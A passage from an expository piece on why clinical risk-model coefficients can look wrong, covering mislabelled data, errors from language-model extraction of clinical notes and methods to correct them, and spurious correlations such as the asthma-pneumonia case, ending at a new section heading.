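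*Typical Angina, Reversed* (Pattabhi, 2026) showed that the documented chest pain labels are backwards. The raw records from three of the centres list the three defining features of typical angina separately, and 93–96% of the patients with code 4 had all of them. The Cleveland records lack this detail, so Pattabhi refitted a logistic regression that the original researchers had published in 1986. Their coefficient for pain was −1.10 per step away from typical angina. The stored codes give +1.10, while the reversed codes give −1.10 and also reproduce the published intercept. Anyone who trusts the documentation will therefore conclude that each step away from typical angina triples the odds of disease, when it actually divides them by three.

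The mistake dates from 1990 or earlier and lasted partly because it barely affects predictions. Logistic regression had the same AUC, 0.903, with either coding. Pattabhi then used Claude, a language model, to check how 124 papers interpret models fitted to these data, and reviewed its findings. Of the 32 papers that stated a direction for a type of chest pain, 22 repeated the error, and nine of those gave a clinical explanation for the wrong direction. One described asymptomatic chest pain as "the most severe out of the four types". None of the 124 pointed out the reversal. The search required the word "asymptomatic", so the error may be less common in the wider literature. The doctors' expectation was right, and the nine explanations show how easily people can find a clinical reason for a mislabelled coefficient.

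### When the note is silent

If a note doesn't mention diabetes, the patient may not have it, or the doctor may have had more urgent things to write about. A yes-or-no feature usually records "no" in both cases.

In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) measured how this convention affects clinical risk scores, which add up points for findings such as age, blood pressure and test results. The study used 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six common scores, with each input missing from the note 30% of the time. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled every input as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then computed the range of possible totals and sent a question to a simulated doctor only if the answer could change the patient's risk category.

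In the HEART score for chest pain, for example, 0 to 3 points means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate risk. The troponin blood test adds up to two points. If a patient has two documented points and no troponin result, the total could be anything from 2 to 4, so the missing result could move the patient from low to moderate risk. If the patient has no documented points, the troponin result can't change the category by itself.

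This system put 99.4% of patients in the right category. Treating unknown inputs as normal lowered the figure to 91.2% and put 8.5% of patients in a category below their true one. Nearly all the added errors came from this rule, since the model misread a missing input as "absent" only about once in 45 cases.

Half of the synthetic cases were undetermined by design, so 8.5% is not an estimate for real patients. Real notes may well be worse. Vera Zúñiga also examined 584 published case reports, and only 52% contained enough information to determine the risk category. For the HEART score, the figure was 13%.

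Much of the effect of a question's wording also comes from how models choose between "no" and "unknown". In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had two sizes of GPT-5.4 answer 17 questions about hospital discharge summaries with "yes", "no" or "not documented", using three versions of the instructions. Most of the disagreement between versions disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". Yes-or-no features are therefore less sensitive to wording, but only because they combine patients found not to have a condition with patients who were never asked about it.

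Agreement was lower for the main reason for admission, which the models chose from 47 options. Changing the wording changed the answer for about one note in eight, and switching models changed it for nearly half of the notes.

### How often language models get it wrong

Published error rates vary widely with the task. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) used two Gemini models and simpler rules to convert 300,720 discharge summaries into tables. Three doctors then checked samples against the original text. Accuracy per item ranged from 92.2% for test results to 99.8% for allergies. It was 95.2% for past medical history, the source of many features in clinical models. But a history contains many items, and only 72.8% of histories were entirely correct.

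Across all sections, the doctors counted 231 omissions and 14 fabrications. Omissions are the greater worry for a regression, because a missing item is usually recorded as a "no".

Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, got much worse results when they asked 46 models whether 380 patients had each of 29 conditions. The model with the best overall score, Llama 3.3 70B, found 75.6% of the conditions that human readers had marked, and 69.7% of its "yes" answers were correct. GPT-4 found fewer, 60.9%, but 83.1% of its "yes" answers were correct. These models are now old. The task was also harder than copying out a list, because the models had to infer some diagnoses from medications or laboratory results.

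Error rates differ between features too. The models in *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* did well on diabetes and obesity but worse on pain and family history. Training on the task can help when a model handles one condition at a time. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* reports 95% accuracy across six groups of conditions for a fine-tuned model.

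All these figures are measured against human readings, which are sometimes wrong. A review for *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* found that about 7.5% of the routine data staff had entered by hand were wrong. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025), some of the system's apparent errors were diagnoses that the human annotators had missed. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a prostate cancer study protocol, therefore sorts disagreements into extraction errors, annotator errors and ambiguous source text. A better prompt can fix only the extraction errors, and ambiguous text limits the accuracy of any method.

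### Errors unrelated to the outcome

The effect on a coefficient depends on which patients the errors fall on as well as on how many there are. Start with an extractor whose errors are unrelated to the outcome: among patients who have the condition, it misses the same share of those who die as of those who survive, and its false alarms are just as even-handed. Let r₁ be the true risk of death with the condition and r₀ the risk without it. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recorded "yes" values that are correct, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of recorded "no" values that are correct. Each recorded group is a mixture of patients with and without the condition, so

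observed risk for "yes" = PPV × r₁ + (1 − PPV) × r₀

observed risk for "no" = (1 − NPV) × r₁ + NPV × r₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed difference = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (r₁ − r₀)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a condition and a 30% risk of death, while the other 800 have a 10% risk. An extractor that finds the condition in 70% of those who have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those who don't would record 180 patients as "yes", 140 of them correctly, and 820 as "no", 760 correctly. The PPV is 0.78 and the NPV is 0.93. The true difference of 20 percentage points is multiplied by PPV + NPV − 1, or 0.71, which leaves about 14 points.

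The factor is negative only if PPV and NPV add up to less than 1, which means that the condition is less common among patients recorded as "yes" than among those recorded as "no". The extractor would then be worse than random guessing. Reversed labels, like those for chest pain in the UCI data, can make the factor negative, but frequent errors alone cannot.

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug safety models, derives a parallel rule for comparing how common a feature is in two groups. Its shrinkage factor is sensitivity + specificity − 1, where sensitivity is the share of true cases that the extractor finds and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves out. This factor always has the same sign as the one in the earlier rule.

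Simulation results in *Linking Potentially Misclassified Healthy Food Access to Diabetes Prevalence* (2025) closely match the formula, although the simulation estimated a ratio of prevalences instead of a difference in risks. With an NPV of 0.75 and PPVs of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the formula predicts coefficients that are 75%, 65%, 55% and 45% too small. The simulated biases, read as proportions of the true coefficient, were 75%, 65%, 55% and 46%.

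For Llama 3.3, the counts Mukherjee and colleagues report imply an NPV of about 0.96 across all conditions combined. The shrinkage factor is then about 0.65, so a true difference of 20 points would appear as 13. If a model has only one feature, this kind of error can make the coefficient smaller than expected or the feature seem less relevant, but it can't by itself reverse the coefficient's sign. It does move the coefficient closer to zero, where chance is more likely to reverse the sign.

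### Errors that depend on the outcome

Extraction errors can easily correlate with the outcome. If a patient dies within hours of arriving, the notes may describe the emergency and leave out chronic conditions. A program that records unmentioned conditions as absent will then miss chronic conditions mainly in patients who died.

Suppose that, in the same 1,000 patients, the extractor never reports the condition in someone who doesn't have it. Among patients who do have it, the extractor finds it in 90% of those who survived but only 30% of those who died.

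| | Patients | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Do not have it | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Recorded as having it | 144 | 18 | 12.5% |
| Recorded as not having it | 856 | 122 | 14.3% |

The condition now looks slightly protective, because its odds ratio has fallen from 3.86 to 0.86 and its coefficient from +1.35 to −0.15. Yet the extractor classifies 94.4% of patients correctly and produces no false positives. If the same number of errors had been unrelated to the outcome, the risk difference would have shrunk only from 20 percentage points to 18.7.

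An extractor can reverse an association this strong only if it misses the feature much more often in patients who died than in survivors. With 90% detection among survivors, the sign changes only if detection among those who died falls below about 34%. Weaker associations reverse more easily. If the true risks were 12% with the feature and 10% without it, detection of 76% among those who died would be low enough to change the sign.

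False positives can create an association where none exists. CHiLL has more chances to produce a mistaken "yes" in longer notes, and sicker patients may have longer notes. If an extractor wrongly reports a condition in 15% of readmitted patients and 5% of the others, a condition that nobody has will get an odds ratio of 3.35. This may explain why coronary atherosclerosis is a top feature in McInerney and colleagues' readmission model, though nobody has checked.

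*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulates a related problem, in which a language model reads notes to identify patients who had a side effect of a drug. The drug's true coefficient is 1.0.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses mostly side effects in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses mostly side effects in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

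The least accurate annotator produced the estimate closest to the truth. In this example, the errors are in the outcome and depend on a feature. The same result applies when the errors are in a feature and depend on the outcome, because the odds ratio between two variables is the same whichever one is the outcome.

Reversed signs also occur with real annotations. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, and compared the resulting regressions with ones based on human labels. When the human labels showed a significant difference between two groups of texts, the models' labels showed a significant difference in the opposite direction in about 4% of cases for the best models and 16% for the worst. More accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but some tasks with very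 accurate labels still produced many.

These percentages don't transfer directly to clinical features, because the texts were sources such as tweets and manifestos, the models labelled the outcome rather than a feature, and the best model was GPT-4o. But Baumann and colleagues show that annotation errors can reverse a statistically significant result even when no one is trying to mislead.

### An error in one feature can flip another

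A coefficient can also look wrong because of an error in a different feature. In the earlier example, the overlapping features A and B correlate 0.8 with each other and 0.3 and 0.5 with the outcome, which gives them linear regression coefficients of −0.28 and 0.72. Suppose A is recorded perfectly but B has a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half the variance in its recorded values comes from the true values and half is noise.

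Noise that is unrelated to everything else multiplies each of B's correlations by the square root of its reliability, here 0.71. B's correlation with the outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.354, and its correlation with A falls from 0.8 to 0.566. The formula for two features then gives

coefficient of A = (0.3 − 0.566 × 0.354) / (1 − 0.566²) = 0.10 / 0.68 = +0.15

A's coefficient has changed sign although every value of A is correct. This happens because B is measured with noise, and A provides some of the missing information about the true B. Among patients with the same recorded B, those one unit higher on A average 0.588 units higher on the true B. A's coefficient therefore includes 0.588 × 0.722 = 0.425 of B's effect in addition to its own −0.278, for a total of 0.147.

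| Reliability of B | Coefficient of A |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.28 |
| 0.9 | −0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.15 |
| 0 | +0.30 |

In this example the noise makes an odd-looking coefficient look normal, but noise can also make a normal one look odd. If both correlations with the outcome had the opposite sign, A would be harmful (+0.28) once the model accounts for B, and B would be protective (−0.72). A might be a past heart attack and B a drug that doctors prescribe after one. If the extractor often gets the drug wrong, the heart attack will have a coefficient of −0.15 and look protective. A doctor who checks the heart attack column against the charts will find nothing wrong. An audit therefore has to include the features correlated with the suspicious one.

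A modern extractor can have a reliability near 0.5. For a yes-or-no feature, the equivalent of reliability is the squared correlation between recorded and true values. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, Llama 3.3's pooled answers were about 91% accurate, but their squared correlation with the human labels was about 0.46. Most patients don't have most conditions, so an extractor can be right about nearly everyone and still be poor at identifying who is ill. For past medical history, Schwethelm and colleagues found that 97.5% of extracted items were correct and that the models found 97.5% of the items in the notes. At those rates, a condition that affects 15% of patients would have a reliability of about 0.94, and A's coefficient would be about −0.19 instead of −0.28.

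### Correcting coefficients with a hand-checked subsample

Checking a sample of records by hand can be enough to estimate extraction errors and correct for their effect. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes that corrections generally need such a sample or repeated measurements of the same patients.

*Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) gives a method for the Cox model, a regression for the time until an event such as death. In the hand-checked sample, the researcher regresses each true feature on all the recorded ones. The slopes show how the effect of each true feature has spread over the recorded features, so the researcher can use them to reverse that spread.

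Regressing true B on A and recorded B gives slopes of 0.588 for A and 0.265 for recorded B. The uncorrected coefficients are 0.147 for A and 0.191 for B, with B in its original units. Dividing 0.191 by 0.265 gives B's true coefficient of 0.72. Subtracting 0.588 × 0.72 from 0.147 gives A's true coefficient of −0.28.

Sondhi tested the method on simulated data with 300 hand-checked patients and 1,500 others. Extraction errors roughly halved one yes-or-no feature's coefficient, from 0.50 to about 0.24, and the correction brought it back to within 0.02 of the true value on average. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 3.8% of the time before correction and 94.4% after. The method is approximate for yes-or-no features, and in harder simulations the intervals for these features contained the true value only 86–88% of the time. Accuracy figures cannot replace the slopes, because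 two extractors with identical precision and recall can distort the coefficients differently.

Sondhi's method also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome. When they aren't, the researcher has to estimate error rates separately for patients with and without the outcome. In the example of 1,000 patients, 56 of the 856 recorded as "no" (6.5%) actually have the condition. Suppose a researcher learns this from a hand-checked sample and reclassifies 6.5% of the "no" group, ignoring who died. That moves 8 patients who died and 48 who survived into the group with the condition. The corrected risks of death are then 13% with the condition and 14.3% without it, so the sign is still wrong.

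Splitting the sample by outcome shows that 34% of the "no" values are wrong among patients who died, but only 1.9% among survivors. Reclassifying at those rates moves 42 deaths and 14 survivors, which restores the true risks of 30% and 10%. This calculation assumes that the sample's error rates are exact. In a random sample of 100 patients, only about 12 would have died and been recorded as "no", so the 34% would be very uncertain. It would be better to check a larger share of the deaths and account for that in the analysis.

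More general methods apply the same idea to regressions with many features. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two families, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, which combine automatic labels for everyone with human labels for a sample. It finds that keeping the language model's probabilities, instead of only its top answer, makes the estimates more precise. *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (2026) extends the approach to survival studies in which both features and outcomes contain errors and researchers can review only some charts.

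These corrections make the estimates less precise. Baumann and colleagues found that two of them brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. When the hand-checked sample is small, a doctor may not be able to tell whether the corrected coefficient is positive or negative. In the food access simulation, which was an easier setting, checking 10% of the records removed nearly all of the bias.

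A corrected coefficient describes patients who truly have the condition, so it is the right one to compare with a doctor's expectation. For prediction, the uncorrected coefficients are better if the model will keep using the same extractor with the same pattern of errors, because they reflect how strongly a recorded "yes" predicts the outcome. But errors that depend on the outcome may not keep the same pattern. An extractor trained on notes from complete hospital stays may miss kidney disease mainly in patients who died, but at the bedside it has to read notes written before doctors know who will die.

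## Correlations that hold in the data but fail in use

Even when every value in the data is correct, a coefficient can mislead the people who use the model. It may reflect how one hospital treated its patients, which patients it admitted or which tests its doctors ordered. Such a pattern would show up again in new patients from the same hospital under the same care, but it may disappear or reverse where doctors want to use the model.

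### Spurious relative to a use

A spurious correlation is an association that is real in the training data but will not hold in the setting where the model is meant to be used, or for the decision it is meant to inform. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on how the model will be used. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, gives the example of a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. An insurer that uses it to set prices and reserves wants predictions that reflect the treatment patients receive. But if a doctor uses the same model to decide whom to send home, some of its coefficients may be dangerously wrong.

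A model may be used at a different hospital, in a different period or for a different decision than in training. In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) treat the first two changes together, because they define a site as a location in time and space. They describe how a model built from hospital records often does well at its original hospital and much worse at a second one. Adding the second hospital's data to the training set solves the problem there, but at a third hospital the predictions may be little better than guesses.

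A change of decision is harder to notice, because the hospital and the patients can stay exactly the same. A model trained on past patients estimates

P(death | features, under the care that such patients usually got)

whereas a doctor who is thinking of sending someone home needs

P(death | features, if the patient goes home)

The two can differ even if the model has unlimited data from the right hospital.

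People often use "spurious" to mean "not causal", but a correlation can be one without being the other. D-dimer doesn't cause blood clots, but doctors can expect it to accompany them at any hospital, so the correlation isn't spurious for predicting clots. In the pneumonia data, asthma probably did help patients survive, because it got them better treatment, but the correlation was still spurious for deciding whom to send home.

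### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia case comes from a mid-1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh. Hospital care for pneumonia cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care, according to figures cited in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham et al., 2005). The researchers wanted a model that could identify patients who would be safe at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis et al., 1997) compared eight models on 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of the patients died. Among the roughly 30% of test patients that each model ranked safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

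One of the methods produced if-then rules. To avoid false reassurance, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues weighted a death in the "low risk" group more heavily than a survivor in the "high risk" group when tuning it (*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, 1995). When a death counted 30 times as much, the rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group, and only 15 of those 1,521 died.

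Another rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the researchers asked the project's doctors about it, and Caruana later added some detail. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing, so they seek care early. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients and may send them directly to intensive care. The early, intensive treatment could leave asthmatics with a lower death rate than other pneumonia patients.

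A causal diagram would include an arrow from asthma to death, representing the direct increase in risk, and a second path through intensive care, representing a decrease. If the model doesn't include treatment, the asthma coefficient combines both effects.

Some invented numbers show how the second path can win. Suppose that without intensive care, pneumonia kills 20% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients. Hospitals give intensive care to 90% of the asthmatics and to nobody else, and it cuts an asthmatic's risk to 5%. The observed risk among asthmatics is then

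0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

The odds ratio for asthma is (0.065 / 0.935) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.63. Without intensive care it would have been 2.25.

The model's prediction that 6.5% of asthmatics will die is correct as long as hospitals keep giving them intensive care. But suppose a hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. It will send the asthmatics home and keep the other patients. If the asthmatics' risk at home is the 20% they face without intensive care, 200 of every 1,000 will die instead of 65. Tests on held-out patients from the original hospitals would not reveal this danger, because the asthmatics among them also got intensive care.

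The coefficient also depends on local habits, so it can fail at another hospital even if the decision stays the same:

| Asthmatics who get intensive care | Observed risk | Odds ratio for asthma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.25 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.29 |
| 67% | 10% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 6.5% | 0.63 |
| All | 5% | 0.47 |

If intensive care had lowered an asthmatic's risk only to 10%, asthma would not have looked protective even if every asthmatic had received it. A treatment can reverse a sign only if it leaves high-risk patients safer than patients who never seemed to need it. That requires a large effect, which is a reason to take seriously the doctors' other suggestion, that asthmatics arrived early.

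The intensive-care explanation is also a conjecture. The 2015 paper presents it as fact, but in Caruana's later account the doctors say "probably". Neither account gives how many asthmatics went to intensive care.

The project's neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression (on one dataset the AUC was 0.86 against 0.77), but the researchers decided not to try them on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they worried about other problems they couldn't find because nobody could read the networks. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable additive model to the same 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two problems the earlier project had missed. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds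 in clinical practice* estimates from these data that the odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain.

#### What went wrong?

Caruana attributes the problem to the data. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, attribute it to a missing variable and suggest adding a feature for whether a lung specialist has recently seen the patient. Lasko and colleagues argue that the model predicted something different from what its users wanted to know.

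Lasko and colleagues make the stronger case. More data of the same kind would only have made the 6.5% estimate more precise. The specialist feature would help if asthmatics got better care because they saw a specialist, but not if hospitals send them to intensive care whether or not they have seen one.

Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that they were assuming that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had stated the same assumption in 1995. Their data covered only inpatients, so they couldn't check it. The ideal experiment would have assigned patients to home or hospital at random, but Cooper and colleagues ruled it out as unethical.

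The 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues partly addressed this problem. Its 2,287 patients included people treated at home, and its outcome included death, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. An asthmatic who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care would therefore no longer count as a success. But doctors had still chosen who went home, so the data can't directly show what would have happened to the admitted patients if they had been sent home.

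#### Adding the treatment to the model

When the records include the treatment, an analyst can add it to the model and see whether the coefficient changes sign. In the study of metabolic acidosis in newborns, fever in the mother during labour looked slightly protective, with an odds ratio of 0.86. Doctors expected the opposite, because a higher temperature increases the body's need for oxygen. One possible explanation is that doctors respond to a fever by performing a caesarean, which may prevent the acidosis. Adding caesarean delivery to the model raised the odds ratio for fever to 1.08.

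Other changes also restored the expected sign, which makes that explanation less convincing. Raising the cut-off for a fever from 37.8°C to 38.5°C gave an odds ratio of 1.43. Splitting the women by pain relief gave 3.16 for those without an epidural, but 0.47 for those with one. The original odds ratio of 0.86 had a confidence interval of 0.68 to 1.08, so there may have been nothing to explain. An analyst who stops at the first change that produces the expected sign can easily settle on the wrong cause.

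### Blood donors who seem protected from anaemia

Each blood donation removes iron, so researchers building a model to predict low haemoglobin expected frequent donors to be at higher risk. Instead, the odds ratio for the number of donations in the past two years was 0.92 (confidence interval 0.90 to 0.93). If that applies to each extra donation, a donor with five more donations would have about a third lower odds of low haemoglobin.

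The model left out the donors' earlier haemoglobin levels. Blood banks turn away people whose haemoglobin is too low, so anyone who has donated many times probably has a naturally high level. Earlier haemoglobin therefore affects both the number of donations and present haemoglobin, which makes the two correlated even if donating has no effect on haemoglobin.

For example, suppose 5% of people with naturally high haemoglobin and 20% of everyone else will have a low reading at their next visit, however often they have donated. If 80% of frequent donors but only 40% of occasional donors have naturally high haemoglobin, then 8% of frequent donors and 14% of occasional donors will have a low reading, an odds ratio of 0.53. At a blood bank that turned nobody away, the share with naturally high haemoglobin might be the same in both groups, and the odds ratio would then be 1.

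When the researchers added the previous haemoglobin reading to the model, the odds ratio moved from 0.92 to 1.00 (0.98 to 1.02). This removed the apparent protection but didn't produce the harm they had expected. Perhaps the wait between donations lets most people recover their iron, or one earlier reading doesn't fully capture a person's natural haemoglobin level.

The original 0.92 is good for predicting who will have low haemoglobin at the same blood bank next month, but it would be spurious for deciding how often to invite a donor back, since it suggests that donating more often prevents anaemia.

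### Men, women and suspected thrombosis

A correlation can also come from how patients enter a study. Deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, is somewhat less common in men than in women. Yet in a study of patients with a suspected clot, being male had an odds ratio of 1.84 (1.41 to 2.40) for having one.

If family doctors think of thrombosis as a women's problem, they may refer women on weaker suspicion. A larger share of the women in the study will then not have a clot, which makes men's risk look higher by comparison. In a causal diagram, sex and thrombosis (through its symptoms) both have arrows leading to the decision to refer. Studying only referred patients therefore creates a link between sex and thrombosis that is absent from the population, or distorts an existing one.

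To show that uneven recruitment could explain the result, statisticians assumed that women without thrombosis had been twice as likely as men to enter the study, and gave each of these women a weight of one half. The odds ratio fell to 0.92 (0.62 to 1.36).

But the factor of two was an assumption, and the reversal depends on it. Halving the number of women without a clot doubles the odds of thrombosis among women, which halves the odds ratio for men from 1.84 to 0.92. If women without a clot had been 1.5 times as likely to enter, the odds ratio would be 1.23, and men would still appear to be at higher risk. With a factor of three, it would be 0.61. The selection would have to exceed a factor of 1.84 to reverse the sign, and the calculation provides no evidence that the selection happened.

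Even if it did, 1.84 may be the right odds ratio for some users. A doctor who applies the model to patients referred in the same way wants to know how likely a clot is in someone already suspected of having one. The coefficient would be spurious in a screening programme for the general public, or at a clinic where doctors refer men and women on the same grounds.

Selection might also explain the asthma result, because all the patients in the Pittsburgh data were in hospital. If doctors admit asthmatics even with mild pneumonia, hospitalised asthmatics will be less ill on average than other hospitalised patients. Suppose mild pneumonia kills 2% of patients and severe pneumonia 15%, with or without asthma. If half of the admitted asthmatics but only a fifth of the other patients have mild pneumonia, 8.5% of the asthmatics and 12.4% of the others will die, giving an odds ratio of 0.66. That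 is almost the same as in the intensive-care example, although here asthma is harmless and treatment plays no part. The Pittsburgh models did adjust for many signs of severity, such as blood pressure and breathing rate, so selection could explain the result only to the extent that those measurements missed differences in severity.

### Tests that predict the outcome whatever the result

Doctors order a test because they suspect something, so the order itself carries information about the patient. Agniel (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 laboratory tests. For 233 of them (86%), whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

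The patient's condition affects both the outcome and the doctor's suspicion, and the suspicion leads to the test. Suppose a hospital tests 20% of its emergency patients for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Of those tested, 30% are having a heart attack, compared with 1% of the others. The feature "had a troponin test" then has an odds ratio of 42. If another hospital has the same mix of patients but tests all of them, 6.8% of those tested will be having a heart attack. A model trained on the first hospital's data with only this feature would predict 30% for every one of them.

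*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* calls test orders, prescriptions, diagnoses and other products of a doctor's decisions "clinician-initiated data". The study used billing records from nearly 43 million hospital stays to find out how much can be predicted from doctors' behaviour. *Behind the paper*, the researchers' own summary, reports an AUC of 0.89 for predicting death in hospital. The model used about 120 features per patient, covering what doctors did and some basic facts about the patient and the hospital. Its AUC was close to that of published models that used an average of 217,000 features per patient from full medical records.

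The authors infer that models may be "looking over the shoulder" of the doctor, so their predictions may add nothing to what doctors already suspect. A model trained on all patients also did considerably worse on those with a diagnosed heart attack, for whom inferring the diagnosis could no longer improve its performance. This result fits their explanation, though AUC is usually lower in any group of similar patients.

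Recording habits can produce odd curves as well as odd coefficients. In the pneumonia data, the hospitals' database stored both normal and missing values as zero. When Caruana and colleagues plotted risk against heart rate, 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and were at low risk, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The association between a zero and low risk is real, because a zero means that nobody noted anything worrying. But if a hospital enters a healthy patient's true rate, say 80, the prediction will come from a part of the curve where the model had no data.

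The same thing can happen with test codes. Lasko and colleagues point out that two hospitals may give equivalent tests different codes even if both use LOINC, a standard system for identifying laboratory tests. A model that uses the first hospital's code would then treat patients at the second as if nobody had ordered the test. Reporting habits may also affect models that use free text, if McInerney and colleagues are right that radiologists who see an apical lucency often don't mention a collapsed lung.

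### Information from after the outcome

Leakage occurs when the training data contain information that will not exist when someone uses the model. The other correlations in this section might still hold for new patients at the original hospital, but a correlation due to leakage fails everywhere.

A correlation typically holds in the data but fails in use when the features include a consequence of the outcome. Suppose a model is meant to predict sepsis several hours ahead, but its features come from the whole hospital stay. Doctors give a certain antibiotic to 80% of patients after diagnosing sepsis and to 10% of other patients, so the antibiotic has an odds ratio of 36 in the training data. But when the model is used, several hours before diagnosis, only 10% of each group has received the antibiotic, so the odds ratio is 1.

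A doctor who reads this model might not object, because antibiotics and sepsis obviously go together. Other leaks look strange. Lasko and colleagues describe a common mistake in which researchers use sepsis patients' records only from admission until the sepsis begins, but use the full stay for everyone else. The patients without sepsis then have longer records, so time since admission can look protective. Coming off a ventilator can also look protective, because it usually happens near the end of a stay. Lasko and colleagues also mention that if researchers collect most of their positive cases from one source and number those patients first, a low patient number will predict the disease.

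In a milder version of this problem, the information is available when the model makes its prediction but comes too late to be useful. For example, a fever and a racing heart may precede the official diagnosis of sepsis by an hour or two. A model can legitimately use them, but by then the doctor at the bedside can probably see that the patient has sepsis.

### What these patterns reveal about care

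Some researchers argue that not all such correlations should be treated as errors. Lasko and colleagues note that human experts rely on the same kind of information. For example, a radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why. They also warn that if patterns specific to one hospital are as common as they suspect, removing them all could ruin a model's predictions. Agniel concludes that the processes behind the records can give insight into patients' health, provided analysts model them explicitly.

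In a 2022 preprint, *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues tried to learn from these patterns. They started from the observation that doctors often begin a treatment when a measurement passes a round number, although the danger to the patient rises smoothly. *npj Digital Medicine* published a revised version in November 2025 as *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*.

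Suppose the untreated risk of death is 10% when some blood marker is at 3, 14% at 4 and 18% at 5, and that treatment keeps the risk at 10% at any higher level. Doctors should start treating at 3. If their guideline sets the threshold at 5, the observed risk will climb to 18% just below 5 and then drop suddenly to 10%. A patient at 6 will appear safer than a patient at 4. If doctors follow the guideline only loosely, the risk will fall more gradually, and the curve will have a hump. In either case, the implausible shape would be a sign that patients between 3 and 5 need treatment and aren't getting it.

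The researchers looked for such shapes by fitting additive models to the old pneumonia data and to three versions of the MIMIC records, which cover 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays that included intensive care. They built the curves from decision trees, which can represent sudden jumps that smoother methods would blur. To test for a jump, they replaced a short stretch of the curve with a straight line and measured how much worse the altered curve fitted the observed deaths. To find humps, they looked for places where the curve changed from rising to falling. They ignored dips, because most measurements have a healthy range in the middle where risk is lowest.

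| Measurement | Data | Pattern in the risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Pneumonia | Jumps when pressure falls below 80 mmHg |
| Blood urea nitrogen (a sign of kidney trouble) | Pneumonia | Climbs steeply from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays level up to 80 |
| Creatinine (another sign of kidney trouble) | Pneumonia | Falls above 5 mg/dL |
| Creatinine | Newest MIMIC | Highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL, much lower beyond |
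| Sodium | All three MIMIC versions | Rises above 145 mEq/L, then falls from 150 |
| Age | MIMIC | Early jumps at 50, 55 and 60 fade in later data; the one at 80 remains |

The newest MIMIC data also include treatments, so the researchers could check their explanation. Patients were more likely to get water and electrolyte replacement at the sodium levels where risk began to fall. Continuous dialysis use rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL. The researchers conclude that giving dialysis to more patients with moderately high creatinine might save lives.

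The sodium result is more persuasive than the creatinine result because it appears in all three versions of the data and the treatment changes at the expected sodium level. The match is looser for creatinine because dialysis first becomes more common at 3 mg/dL, where the range of highest risk begins, not where it ends. Another possible explanation is that people on long-term dialysis, who can have very high creatinine without being newly ill, may be safer than patients whose kidneys have just begun to fail. The researchers acknowledge that some jumps may come from ranges with few patients, and that proving a causal link would take prospective studies.

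They also warn against using such a model to decide who gets treated. In all three versions of MIMIC, patients with sodium above 155 had a lower risk of death than patients at 145. A hospital that prioritized patients with the highest predicted risk could therefore take treatment away from patients whom that treatment was keeping alive.

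## Mistaken expert expectations

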